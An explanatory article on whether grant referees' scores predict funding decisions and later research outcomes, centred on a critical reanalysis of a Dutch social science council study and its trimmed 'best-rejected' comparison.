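# How well expert referees predict later outcomes: the evidence from grant peer review

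## Referee scores, funding decisions and later outcomes

In grant peer review, research funders ask experts to judge applications and use those judgments to help choose which to support. Funders use it to allocate more than 95 percent of academic research funding in medicine, according to a literature review cited in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), an analysis of 134,000 reviews from four funders. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends about $50 billion a year on health research, about four fifths of it through competitive grants. Funders who rely on peer review assume that the applications experts rate highly will lead to better research than the ones they rate poorly. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing scores and decisions with what applicants later published. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, found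 48 studies that compared scores or decisions with applicants' past or later work. The studies' results conflict, partly because they examined different questions and different groups of applicants.

### From submission to citations

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the agency reviews an application for an R01, a grant that typically supports one defined project for up to five years. At least three members of a panel of scientists write critiques and give the application a preliminary score from 1 (the highest impact) to 9. The panel normally discusses the application if its average score is in the better half of those the panel is reviewing. Facing a record number of applications, NIH has for now cut the share discussed to 30–35 percent in most meetings, under its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*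 (2026). After the discussion, every member votes privately, including those who wrote no critique.

NIH staff round the average of the reviewers' votes to one decimal place and multiply it by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases. R01 applications also get a percentile score, which Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, define as the percentage of the panel's applications that scored as well or better. Lower is better on both scales, so if peer review predicts later citations, NIH scores should correlate negatively with them.

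The institute that would fund the work makes the decision, not the review panel. Its staff weigh the scores and critiques against priorities and budget, then draw up a funding plan for the institute's leaders. Some institutes used to publish a payline, the percentile cutoff for applications they would normally fund. NIH (2025) announced a common strategy, in force since January 2026, under which institutes consider peer review alongside health priorities, workforce needs and available money. NIH (2026) confirmed that the strategy does not allow paylines. In August 2026 the agency proposed withholding final scores and percentiles even from its own program staff, who would see the written critiques and which of three broad categories each application fell into. One reason it gave was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected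 that scores that cannot distinguish between two closely matched applications may still separate the strongest from the weakest. Both are empirical claims, and nearly all the NIH evidence dates from before the January 2026 change.

In other systems the referees sit outside the panel. The Swiss National Science Foundation sends each proposal to at least two external experts. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026), in *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, counted about 3.5 reports per proposal across 11,385 proposals, and they add that it is generally unclear how much such reports influence funding decisions. The European Commission typically has three experts write separate evaluations and then agree on a joint one. Buljan, Pina and colleagues (2024), in *Are numerical scores important for grant assessment?*, describe a change to its Innovative Training Networks,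 a scheme that funded 8.2 percent of proposals in 2019. In 2020 the Commission stopped collecting scores from individual experts and kept them only for the joint report, so that call has no individual referee scores to compare with later outcomes.

A funded project may differ from the one the referees read. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, NIH awarded smaller budgets and shorter projects than applicants had requested, and the cuts grew as scores got worse. Papers appear during and after the grant, and citations take longer still. In the studies of publications and citations that Gallo and Glisson collected, the counts typically ended about five years after the funding decision.

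### Three questions, often run together

At the NIH, referees' scores predicted funding decisions. Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH office that runs most of the review panels, examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. Institutes funded 95–96 percent of applications in the best ten percentiles, 57 percent of those between the 15th and 20th, and 3.2 percent of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15 percent of awards went to applications that would not have been funded on score alone. That share ranged from 3 percent at the National Institute on Aging to more than 30 percent at some of the smallest institutes. Such figures measure how closely a funder follows its reviewers, not whether the reviewers were right.

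To test whether scores predict later performance, a researcher has to wait several years and compare the scores with some measure of what the applicants or projects achieved. Scores can fail to predict performance even where they determine every funding decision.

Funding decisions depend on more than referee scores, because discussion can overturn a referee's judgment and staff bring in their own priorities. A funder could therefore choose well with uninformative referees, or choose badly despite good advice. Testing whether decisions pick the better performers requires outcome records for both funded and rejected applicants, so that the two groups can be compared.

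The last two questions concern predictive validity, which is how closely a score or decision correlates with later performance. Convergent validity is how closely a score or decision correlates with another measure of quality available at the time, usually the applicant's earlier papers. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, distinguish the two by the application date, so that publications from before that date are a test of convergent validity and later ones a test of predictive validity.

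Gallo and Glisson report at least some validity in 31 of 34 studies that had a rejected comparison group and in 10 of 14 that had none. They call all of it "predictive", but several of the 34 studies looked only at papers the applicants had already published. Referees can see those papers, and the applicant's track record is one of the four things the Swiss foundation asks them to judge, so agreement between their scores and past citations may show only that they read the CV. Gallo and Glisson also note that past citations are among the strongest predictors of future ones. A referee who based the score on the publication list and ignored the project would therefore still predict later citations to some extent.

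Reliability, a separate property, is how closely referees or panels agree when they judge the same application. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) also includes each reviewer's own consistency. *Peer review of grant applications in biology and medicine* (Reinhart, 2009) measured reliability on 496 Swiss applications with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between the people scoring them. It was 0.45 in biology and 0.20 in medicine. This much disagreement limits how well any single referee's score can predict later outcomes, although referees can also agree and all be wrong.

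### What counts as a good outcome

Most studies measure outcomes by publications and citations because databases record these for thousands of people, funded or not. Only 12 of the 48 studies Gallo and Glisson reviewed used more than one kind of measure.

The simplest measure is a publication count, which counts a minor paper the same as a major one but does identify grants that produced no papers. Gallo and Glisson examined 227 awards of about $1 million each from an anonymous US biomedical program and found that a third had led to no publications. Referees had scored these grants only slightly worse than the others, with a median of 1.9 compared with 1.7 on a scale where 1 is best.

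Citation counts, the number of later works that refer to a paper, are meant to measure its use by other scientists. Bornmann and colleagues point out that they also rise with the paper's number of co-authors, length and age. They can also miss much of what clinical research achieves. Citation habits differ by field, so ten citations may be a lot in mathematics but few in molecular biology. Field-adjusted citations account for this by dividing a paper's count by the average for papers from the same field and year, so a score of 2 means twice the average. A common variant records whether the paper is in the most-cited tenth of its field. Neither version removes the effect of a long author list or a famous journal.

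The h-index of a person or a body of work is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 9, 4, 3 and 0 citations has an h-index of 3, and would still have 3 if the best paper had 5,000. The index therefore does not reflect the rare breakthrough that many funders hope for. It can never fall during a career, which favors older applicants unless evaluators count only papers from a fixed window.

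Patents are closer to practical use, but they are too rare to be a good measure of most grants. According to figures cited by Gallo and Glisson, about 10 percent of NIH grants over three decades led directly to a patent, and about 30 percent produced work that was cited in one. Each patent also draws on many projects, so attributing it to one grant is partly guesswork.

Citations are a disputed measure of how well referees predict outcomes, partly because funders rarely ask referees to predict them. Swiss referees judge the applicants' track record and the project's originality, relevance, methods and feasibility. A referee who called a project feasible was right if the team finished it, even if nobody cited the results. The European criteria are excellence, impact and implementation. The NIH comes closest to asking for a citation forecast, since it defines impact as the likelihood that a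 project will exert "a powerful influence on its field". Citations are a rough measure of influence among researchers, but a poor measure of benefit to patients.

Lindner and Nakamura go further and reject citation metrics alone as a measure of scientific impact. They argue that authors cite what helps them persuade, so striking positive results collect more citations than equally relevant null ones. They add that some papers with over 1,000 citations have turned out to be invalid or impossible to reproduce. NIH, which now shares part of this concern, observed in its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) that current measures of success rely heavily on publication and citation counts, and asked for indicators of rigor, data sharing and public benefit.

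If referee scores turn out to be unrelated to citations, they might still track sound methods or social value, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Gallo and Glisson cite two studies, from Spain and Austria, that compared the original scores with experts' later grades of the research. The scores predicted the grades in both, though the Austrian analysis relied on strong statistical assumptions.

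### Two ways to measure agreement

Many of the studies report Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that measures how closely two orderings of the same cases agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose referees give each of five applications a mark out of ten, where higher is better, and someone counts citations five years later.

| Application | Referee score | Rank by score | Citations | Rank by citations | Difference in rank, squared |
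|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8.7 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8.2 | 3 | 95 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 7.0 | 4 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With n cases and no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times 24} = 0.5$$

Rho is 1 if the two orderings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. It depends only on order, so it would be the same if C had 950 citations instead of 95. This makes it suitable for citation data, where a few papers receive a large share of the total. However, leaving out cases can change rho a great deal. If the funder had funded only A, B and C, and the researcher could follow only those, rho would be −0.5. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but large samples can have a similar problem called range restriction,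 in which a correlation shrinks because only a narrow range of scores can be observed.

AUC ("area under the curve") suits outcomes that either happen or do not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure. If 50 citations counts as a success, then A and C succeeded and B, D and E failed, which makes six pairs of one success and one failure. A scored better than all three failures, and C scored better than D and E but not B. The success had the better score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Ties count as half, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

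Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports results from two studies, one on predicting funding decisions and the other on predicting later outcomes. Sorrell and colleagues, using 1,561 external reviews of 280 applications, found that the average referee score predicted the funding board's decision with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single referee's score. Lauer and colleagues tested whether percentile scores could identify which of 6,873 grants funded by the NIH heart, lung and blood institute led to a top-tenth paper, and found an AUC of 0.52. The gap between 0.75 and 0.52 doesn't measure how much harder outcomes are to predict than decisions, because the funders differ and the heart institute's figure leaves out every rejected application. The gap is still reason enough not to treat a figure for one as a figure for the other.

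### Why every test is hard

Rejected projects often never happen, so they have no results to compare with their scores. In a study summarized by Gallo and Glisson, Decullier and colleagues followed 481 clinical projects submitted to a French health ministry scheme and found that the funded ones were much more likely to start. Researchers therefore tend either to study only funded projects or to follow rejected applicants, whatever they ended up working on. Comparing applicants is complicated by the funding effect. A grant pays for staff, equipment and time, so funded applicants might publish more than rejected ones even if the panel had chosen them at random.

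## The Dutch social science council: do referee scores predict who is funded?

Neither problem arises in a study of funding decisions, because a funder records a decision on every application, including those it rejects. MaGW, the Dutch research council for the social and behavioral sciences, invited two outside researchers, Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, to study its decisions. Their 2009 paper, *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, examined how closely the council's awards followed the referees' scores and the applicants' publication records. It did not measure later performance, because the applications dated from 2003 to 2005 and it was too early to see what the awards had produced.

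### The applications and the measures

MaGW covers ten disciplines, including psychology, economics, law and demography, and had about €36 million a year to distribute at the time. About half went to the four schemes in the study: an open competition for research projects and three career grants, Veni, Vidi and Vici, for researchers at successively later career stages. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff left out the council's thematic programs, where they expected social benefit to count as well as scientific quality.

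| Scheme | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 629 | 155 | 25% |
| Veni | 428 | 65 | 15% |
| Vidi | 100 | 43 | 43% |
| Vici | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| All | 1,186 | 275 | 23% |

In the open competition, referees commented on each proposal, the applicant replied, and the council had the proposal, CV, reviews and reply when it decided. In the Veni scheme, a committee eliminated some applicants before any proposal went to referees, and later interviewed some of those who remained.

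The referee score is the average of an application's marks on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). One of the scales had only three grades, which van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff coded as 1, 3 and 5. They also converted the marks, from "continue" to "stop", used in the first selection round of the career schemes. A committee made that selection, so some of the "referee" scores seem to include the opinions of people who took part in the decision, which would make the referees look more influential than they were.

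For the publication record, they counted each applicant's papers in the Social Science Citation Index, a database of journals, over the three years ending with the year of application. They then counted the citations those papers had received by February 9, 2007. They call this past performance, but for someone who applied in 2003, it includes at least three years of citations that no referee could have seen. The count leaves out books. They matched papers to people by surname and first initial without correcting mistakes by hand, and such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

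### Funded and rejected applications compared

Funded applications did better on every measure. The measures have different units, so the table also gives each gap in standard deviations, which show how widely applications vary within the two groups.

| Measure | Funded (mean) | Rejected (mean) | Gap in standard deviations | Rank correlation with money received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee score (1 is best) | 1.59 | 2.68 | 1.1 | 0.46 |
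| Citations | 36.0 | 15.6 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Publications | 4.45 | 2.71 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

Funded applicants had more than twice as many citations as rejected ones, but the gap is modest given that citations among the funded ranged from 0 to 593. About a third of the gap probably reflects the mix of disciplines. Psychology, which here includes education research on child-rearing and teaching, received 43 percent of the awards but about a quarter of the rejections. Its applicants averaged 48.5 citations, compared with about 9 for everyone else. Those differences alone would put the funded group some 7 citations ahead. The rejected group also includes a long tail of applicants with few publications, who lower its average. When funded applicants are compared with only the strongest of the rejected, the rejected applicants have the better past record.

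The rank correlations compare each measure with the amount of money an application received, counting a rejection as zero. The sign for referee scores is reversed here, so a positive number means better reviews went with more money. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff call the 0.46 for referee scores moderate. Even perfect agreement would not have produced a correlation of 1, because the 911 rejected applications all received nothing while their referee scores differed. If the council had funded strictly in the referees' order, and given the larger grants to the better scores, the correlation would have been about 0.74. The actual correlation is well below that, so the council did not simply follow its referees, but the link is still substantial.

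Referee scores correlated only weakly with applicants' citations (0.21) and publications (0.20). The referees were mostly scoring something other than the papers listed in the database.

### Predicting the decision

A correlation does not show how often someone who knew the scores could have guessed the decision. For that, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff used discriminant analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of measures that best separates two known groups. It starts by giving every application a single number:

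$$D = w_1 \times \text{referee score} + w_2 \times \text{citations} + w_3 \times \text{publications}$$

Many sets of weights are possible. The method picks the set that puts the averages of the two groups as far apart as possible, relative to how much D varies within each group. In symbols, it maximizes

$$\frac{(\bar{D}_{\text{funded}} - \bar{D}_{\text{rejected}})^2}{\text{variance of } D \text{ within the groups}}$$

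The analyst then sets a cutoff, which lies halfway between the two group averages if both outcomes are treated as equally likely beforehand. The analyst predicts that applications on one side of the cutoff were funded and those on the other side were rejected, then counts how many predictions match the real decisions. A stepwise version adds measures one at a time and leaves out any that do not improve the separation between the two groups.

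Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2007) first tried to predict funding from the publication record alone in *Past performance as predictor of successful grant applications*, an earlier report on the same data. Their stepwise analysis dropped publications because they ranked applicants in almost the same order as citations did (a rank correlation of 0.92). The remaining model amounts to a cutoff of about 26 citations, halfway between the averages for the funded and rejected groups. It correctly classified 96 of the 275 funded applications (35 percent) and 769 of the 911 rejected ones (84 percent). It missed most of the funded applicants because a few heavily cited people had pulled that group's average far above what was typical, which raised the cutoff.

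Adding referee scores changed the result a great deal. The model now correctly classified 231 of 274 funded applications (84 percent) and 550 of 904 rejected ones (61 percent). The analysis excluded eight applications that had no referee score.

Across all applications, the model with referee scores was right 66 percent of the time, and the model without them 73 percent. Overall accuracy depends mostly on how often a model predicts rejection, because the council rejected 77 percent of applications. Guessing "rejected" every time would have been right in 77 percent of cases, more often than either model. A fairer test is to average the percentage of funded applications predicted correctly and the percentage of rejected applications predicted correctly. Any kind of blind guessing gives 50 percent on this test.

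| Rule | Funded, correct | Rejected, correct | All, correct | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "rejected" | 0% | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| Citations | 35% | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| Citations and referee score | 84% | 61% | 66% | 73% |

On this test, citations improve on guessing by 10 points, and referee scores add another 13. These figures overstate how well both models predict, because the same applications were used to choose the weights and to check the predictions. The effect should be small, since there are few weights and more than a thousand cases.

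The model was wrong much more often when it predicted success than when it predicted failure. Of the 593 applications it predicted would fail, 43 (7 percent) won a grant. Of the 585 it predicted would succeed, 231 (39 percent) did. Applicants with poor reviews therefore rarely won a grant, but most applicants with good reviews didn't win one either.

### Law, where citations fail

Law supplied 206 of the applications, and its applicants averaged half a paper and two citations in the database. Their publication record was unrelated to either their referee scores or the money they received. When van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff tried to predict the decisions in law from the publication record alone, they classified 83 percent of the funded applications correctly but only 15 percent of the rejected ones, an average of 49 percent, which is no better than chance. They point out that legal scholars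 write mainly for national readers rather than for international journals. Referee scores correlated with money received about as strongly in law as elsewhere, at 0.43.

That correlation was similar in the other large disciplines, at 0.49 in psychology, 0.42 in economics and 0.45 in sociology. It was not significant in political science, but that field received only about six awards.

Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff conclude that past record predicts funding slightly better within disciplines than across the whole council, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.17. The 0.28 is misleading because it averages only the six disciplines with statistically significant correlations. Counting the other four as zero lowers it to 0.17. The highest correlations were in geography and anthropology, which had 40 and 28 applications, while those in psychology and economics were 0.19 and 0.15.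 When they ran the stepwise analysis within single disciplines with every measure available, only the referee score remained in the model.

### How much freedom the council took

Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff take these results as evidence that the council has considerable freedom to depart from its referees' judgments, and that their reviews play "only an auxiliary role". They note that the council regularly rejects applications the referees liked.

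Awards to poorly reviewed applications are better evidence that the council departed from its referees' advice than rejections of well-reviewed ones. The model predicted that 585 applications would succeed, but the council made fewer than half that many awards, so it would have had to reject about 310 of the 585 even if it had followed its referees exactly. It also funded 43 applications that the model predicted would fail, and one funded application had an average mark of 3.67, between "good" and "fair".

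The 2007 report contains even better evidence. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff plotted the referees' average mark for each proposal against how much the referees disagreed. They disagreed widely about most proposals, which gives a council good reason to form its own view. But some proposals had an average between 1 and 1.5 with little disagreement, meaning nearly all the referees had praised them, and these were spread across all three of the council's categories: funded, fundable but not funded, and not fundable. A tight budget can explain why the council didn't fund some of them, but not why it judged others unfundable.

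Pooling four schemes with different success rates could also make funding decisions appear to follow referee scores less closely than they did, since a score high enough for a Vidi grant might be too low for a Veni grant. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff therefore analyzed each scheme separately. The relationships between scores and decisions became weaker in all but the very small Vici scheme, so pooling does not seem to have hidden a stronger relationship.

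The council funded more women than its referees' scores alone would have. Referees gave women an average score of 2.66 and men 2.32, where lower is better. Women wrote 64 of the 275 best-reviewed applications but received 81 of the 275 awards. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff attribute the difference to the council's policy of encouraging women to pursue research careers. In *Gender-equal funding rates conceal unequal evaluations*, Bol, de Vaan and Van de Rijt (2022) later found a similar pattern. Men received better evaluations, but panels funded women with worse evaluations than men's. They estimate that this shifted €64 million from men to women.

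### What panels do with referee reports

NWO, the national research organization to which MaGW belongs, has disputed the idea that its panels pay referees little attention. It did so in Maessen (2012), *Comment to the Article by van Arensbergen and van den Besselaar*, a reply to a later study of its career grants. According to the two researchers' summary, NWO argued that panels also see the applicant's answer to the reviews and, later, an interview, so a ranking that differs from the referees' is better informed.

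Van den Besselaar and van Arensbergen (2013), in *Talent selection, and the funding of research*, responded with data from two fields. In one, the panel for early-career grants seemed to choose among proposals that scored better than a threshold of about 2.3, averaged across referees. In the other, a proposal for a mid-career grant could win with a score as poor as 3.5. They also doubt that the later information is always an improvement, since an interview may reward stage presence. Both sides could be right about different panels, and van den Besselaar and van Arensbergen acknowledge that few studies had looked at how applicants performed afterward.

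Panel members are often not specialists in an application's topic, and van den Besselaar and van Arensbergen report that members sometimes set aside reviews they disagree with. *The selection of talent as a group process* (van Arensbergen, van der Weijden and van den Besselaar, 2014) reviews research on group decisions that suggests other reasons why a good report might have little effect. Groups spend more time on information that everyone already has than on what only one member knows, and whoever speaks first tends to shape the discussion. But groups that know which member is the expert tend to move toward that person's view. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, so it suggests hypotheses about grant panels more than it describes them.

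Discussion may change fewer outcomes than these findings suggest. Wang cites work by Carpenter and colleagues on a large set of panels, where discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up.

Two British data sets can be compared with the Dutch one. In *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications* (Sorrell, Mcardle and colleagues, 2018), the average referee score predicted health research boards' funding decisions with an AUC of 0.75. For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC is the average of the shares of funded and rejected applications predicted correctly, which gives the Dutch model 0.73. The British boards had already rejected the weakest applications before any referee saw them, which probably made the remaining decisions harder to predict. The board's own score had an AUC of 0.97, so nearly all the error in predicting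 decisions from referee scores came from differences between the referees' scores and the board's. On a scale where 6 is best, referees gave an average of 4.7 and boards 3.7, and the boards' scores were almost twice as spread out.

At the UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), an application without enough support from referees never reaches the panel, according to the council's *Peer review process*. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, put the usual cutoff at an average score of 4.5 out of 6, though the council made exceptions. They analyzed 4,144 proposals and found that strong reviews were necessary but not sufficient. In the council's open call, a fifth of proposals averaging 5.75 or more were not funded. Among proposals averaging between 4.5 and 5, almost half of those from early-career applicants won funding, compared with 11 percent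 in the open call.

One dissenting referee made a large difference. Among proposals with four reviews, 56 percent won funding if every mark was a 5 or 6, but only 22 percent did if one of the four was a 3 or lower. A proposal with a bad review may be a worse proposal. To address this, Jerrim and de Vries used the fact that ESRC applicants can nominate referees, who almost always praise the work. Among proposals with two strong independent reviews, 54 percent were funded if the third review was a strong one from a nominee, and 27 percent if it was a weak independent one. This does not fully solve the problem, because a weak independent review is still some evidence of a worse proposal, but it cannot be strong evidence when the marks of two referees on the same proposal correlate at only about 0.2.

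Referees nominated by applicants gave the top mark 59 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for independent referees. The correlation between the two groups' marks was just 0.07. Yet proposals with the same set of marks had the same chance of funding whether or not one of the marks came from a nominated referee. ESRC decision-makers followed their referees closely, including those the applicants had nominated.

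## The same Dutch data with only the best rejected applicants kept

At MaGW, as at the ESRC, applications with better reviews were more likely to win a grant. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff suspected that a large number of weak applications produced most of this pattern. They dropped the weakest 70 percent or so of the rejected applications and ran the analysis again. The link between referee scores and funding disappeared, and the link between past record and funding turned negative. They concluded that the council could discard the weakest applications but could not pick the best of the rest. However, most of the change in the results comes from how they chose the smaller sample, and other figures from the same council are evidence against their conclusion.

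### Results for the smaller sample

Best-rejected applicants are the rejected applicants who rank highest on a chosen measure. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff first ranked the rejected applicants by citations, with publications as a second criterion, and kept about as many from each scheme as had won grants there. This gave them 277 applications to compare with the 275 funded ones. The council had judged about half of the 277 fundable.

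Funded applicants averaged 4.4 publications and 36 citations, while the best rejected applicants averaged 6.9 and 48. The gap in publications is far larger than chance would normally produce, but the gap in citations is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Van den Besselaar (2009), in *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, a message to a mailing list, described the two groups as no different on citations.

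Publications and citations each had a rank correlation of −0.26 with money received, whereas both correlations had been weakly positive in the full sample. Discriminant analysis classified 58 percent of the applications correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. It correctly classified 70 percent of the funded applications and 47 percent of the best rejected ones. Because the funded applicants now had the weaker average record, the analysis in effect predicted grants for people with shorter publication lists. Within single disciplines, the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

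To compare referee scores, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff chose a different set of best-rejected applications, the 271 with the best reviews. These averaged 1.64 and the funded applications averaged 1.62, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The funded group includes one score of 9, probably a code for a missing score, but removing it makes little difference. In a discriminant analysis, neither the referee score nor the past record helped to separate the two groups.

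They also reported a rank correlation of −0.004 between referee score and grant money, but it rests on only 276 of the 547 cases in the sample. The same analysis counts 276 funded applications, so the coefficient apparently covers only those. If so, it shows that winners with better reviews did not get larger grants, but not whether applicants with better reviews were more likely to win. The earlier report by van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff gives a coefficient of 0.07 for all 550 or so cases, which is not significant either. The correlation therefore did disappear, although the −0.004 is poor evidence of that.

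### How trimming one group favors that group

Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff removed rejected applicants with few citations but kept every funded applicant, and then compared the two groups' citations. This gives the rejected group an advantage unrelated to how the council made its decisions.

The published averages imply that the 277 best rejected applications had about 13,300 citations in total (277 × 48.04), roughly 94 percent of the 14,200 or so for all 911 rejected applications (911 × 15.61). The 634 applications that van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff dropped averaged between one and two citations each.

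If the council had ignored its referees and drawn lots, the winners would have averaged about 20 citations, the same as all applicants together. The losers would also have averaged about 20, but the best 277 of them would have averaged about 60, if citations were as concentrated among them as among the real rejected applicants. The best rejected applicants would then have led the winners by about 60 to 20, whereas they actually led by 48 to 36. The council's winners therefore had far better records than a lottery's winners would have had, even though comparing them with only the best rejected applicants makes the council look worse than a lottery.

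The negative correlations with money have the same cause. Every rejected application counts as zero euros, and almost all the rejected applications left in the sample came from well-cited people.

A simple model shows how closely a council would have to follow past performance to come out ahead in this kind of comparison. Assume that the council forms an overall judgment of each application and funds the top 23 percent. Assume also that judgment and past performance both follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is r. The top 23 percent on judgment average 1.32 on judgment, so their average performance is

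$$\text{funded} = 1.32\,r$$

The rejected average −0.40 on judgment, and so −0.40r on performance. The researcher then keeps the 30 percent of them with the best performance. The top 30 percent of a normally distributed group average 1.15 standard deviations above the group's mean, which gives approximately

$$\text{best-rejected} = -0.40\,r + 1.15\sqrt{1 - 0.45\,r^2}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of performance among rejected applicants. It is slightly below 1 because this group excludes the applicants whose applications the council judged best.

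| Correlation r | Funded | All rejected | Best-rejected | Funded minus all rejected | Funded minus best-rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.34 | −0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.16 | 0.95 | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | −0.24 | 0.81 | 1.03 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | −0.32 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 0.41 |

In the model, the funded group outperforms the full group of rejected applicants whenever the correlation (r) between review scores and later outcomes is positive. When only the best rejected applicants are kept, the funded group is behind until r reaches about 0.6. In the full Dutch sample, funded applicants led by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on publications and citations, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2. At that value, the model predicts that the funded group will be well behind the best rejected applicants, as it was in the Dutch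 data.

The model is a guide to the direction of the result but not its size. Real citation counts are far from normally distributed, and the actual reversal was smaller than 0.8 standard deviations. The lottery calculation leads to the same conclusion without assuming a normal distribution.

Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff predicted that researchers who corrected for the tail in the same way would find similar results in other fields, such as chemistry and the earth sciences. Many probably would, because any funder whose decisions correlate with past record at less than about 0.6 is likely to fail this test. So even if the prediction came true, we might not learn much about the funders.

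They also cited a German evaluation of the Emmy Noether program for postdoctoral researchers, which they said had used their method. Funded applicants had published more than unfunded ones in chemistry and biology, less in medicine, and about the same in physics. It is unclear how far this supports them, because Bornmann, van den Besselaar, Leydesdorff and colleagues described a later article on the program as covering all applicants in medicine and physics, not a selected subgroup.

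### Why the referee scores came out equal

The comparison of referee scores has a related problem. If a basketball coach picks 12 players from 60 candidates and prefers tall ones, the team might not differ in height from the 12 tallest candidates the coach turned down. Height would still have mattered a great deal, because it kept most of the short candidates off the team, but the comparison leaves the short candidates out.

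Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff did much the same with reviews. In the full sample, referee scores correlated with funding largely because the council rejected poorly reviewed applications. The researchers removed those applications by choosing rejected ones with good reviews, and none of the 271 that remained had an average score worse than 3. Because they had picked the rejected group to resemble the funded group on referee score, the score could not do much to separate the two.

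How closely the two averages match depends on the correlation between referee score and the council's judgment. In the model, they match when that correlation is about 0.6. The gap in referee scores between funded applications and all rejected ones was about one standard deviation of all the scores, which in the model also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. A fairly strong link between reviews and decisions would therefore produce two nearly equal averages after this kind of trimming.

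The figures for each of the four schemes support this explanation. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff kept as many rejected applications as funded ones in each scheme, so they dropped most of the rejected applications where grants were scarce and few where grants were common.

| Scheme | Share of rejected applications dropped | Correlation of referee score with money, all applications | The same, after dropping |
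|---|---|---|---|
| Veni | 82% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Open competition | 68% | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Vici | 29% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Vidi | 25% | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The correlation disappeared in the two schemes that lost most of their rejected applications but remained in Vidi and Vici, which lost about a quarter. The Vidi and Vici committees may also have paid more attention to referees when choosing among strong applicants, but this is less likely because Vidi had the lowest correlation of the four schemes in the full sample. The Vici figure is based on only 24 applications.

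### Strong applicants without a grant

The smaller sample does show that the council turned down many applicants who looked as good as its winners on these measures. It did not fund strictly in order of citations or referee scores. People with more than about 26 citations submitted 142 of the rejected applications and 96 of the funded ones, and enough rejected applications had reviews as good as the winners' to fill every place a second time.

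The council had money for 275 grants, so it had to reject some strong applications whatever method it used. Bornmann and colleagues quote Thorngate, Faregh and Young, who similarly found that in Canadian health research many rejected proposals were statistically indistinguishable from an equal number of accepted ones. But a tight budget cannot explain why the Dutch council judged about half of the best-cited rejected applications unfundable.

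Those rejections may still have been correct. A well-cited person can submit a weak proposal, and the council may have cared about a topic's relevance to society or about supporting women's careers. Bornmann and colleagues, whose team included the two people who introduced the comparison, acknowledge that when a funder's criteria are only moderately correlated, the best rejected applicants can easily beat the funded ones on one criterion. The funded applicants may still be better on all the criteria combined.

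### The case for cutting the tail

Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff had good reason to look beyond averages that had been pulled down by applicants who had barely published. A funder hardly needs an elaborate review process to reject those applicants. Choosing among good applications is the difficult and expensive part, and a correlation across all applications can be fairly high even if referees don't help with that choice.

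If reviewers can identify weak applications but cannot rank strong ones, much of the effort spent ranking the strong ones is wasted. In their 2007 report, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff suggested that councils might reject poor applications in a first round and then select at random from the good ones. In the 2009 paper they added that a council could use publication data alone to reject the weakest applications, at some risk to unconventional research. They did not think that missing the best applicants was necessarily a failure, because top researchers may already have enough money and a grant might make more difference to someone who is merely good.

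Their sample is not suited to answering the question, however. They describe it as the "top half" of the applications, but only the rejected applications had to meet a standard to be included. The sample contains all 275 funded applications, 179 of which came from people with fewer than about 26 citations. In the manuscript's abstract, they stated that they could find no correlation between past performance and funding among above-average applicants. In the published abstract, they are more cautious and state only that identifying the best of these applicants "was a problem".

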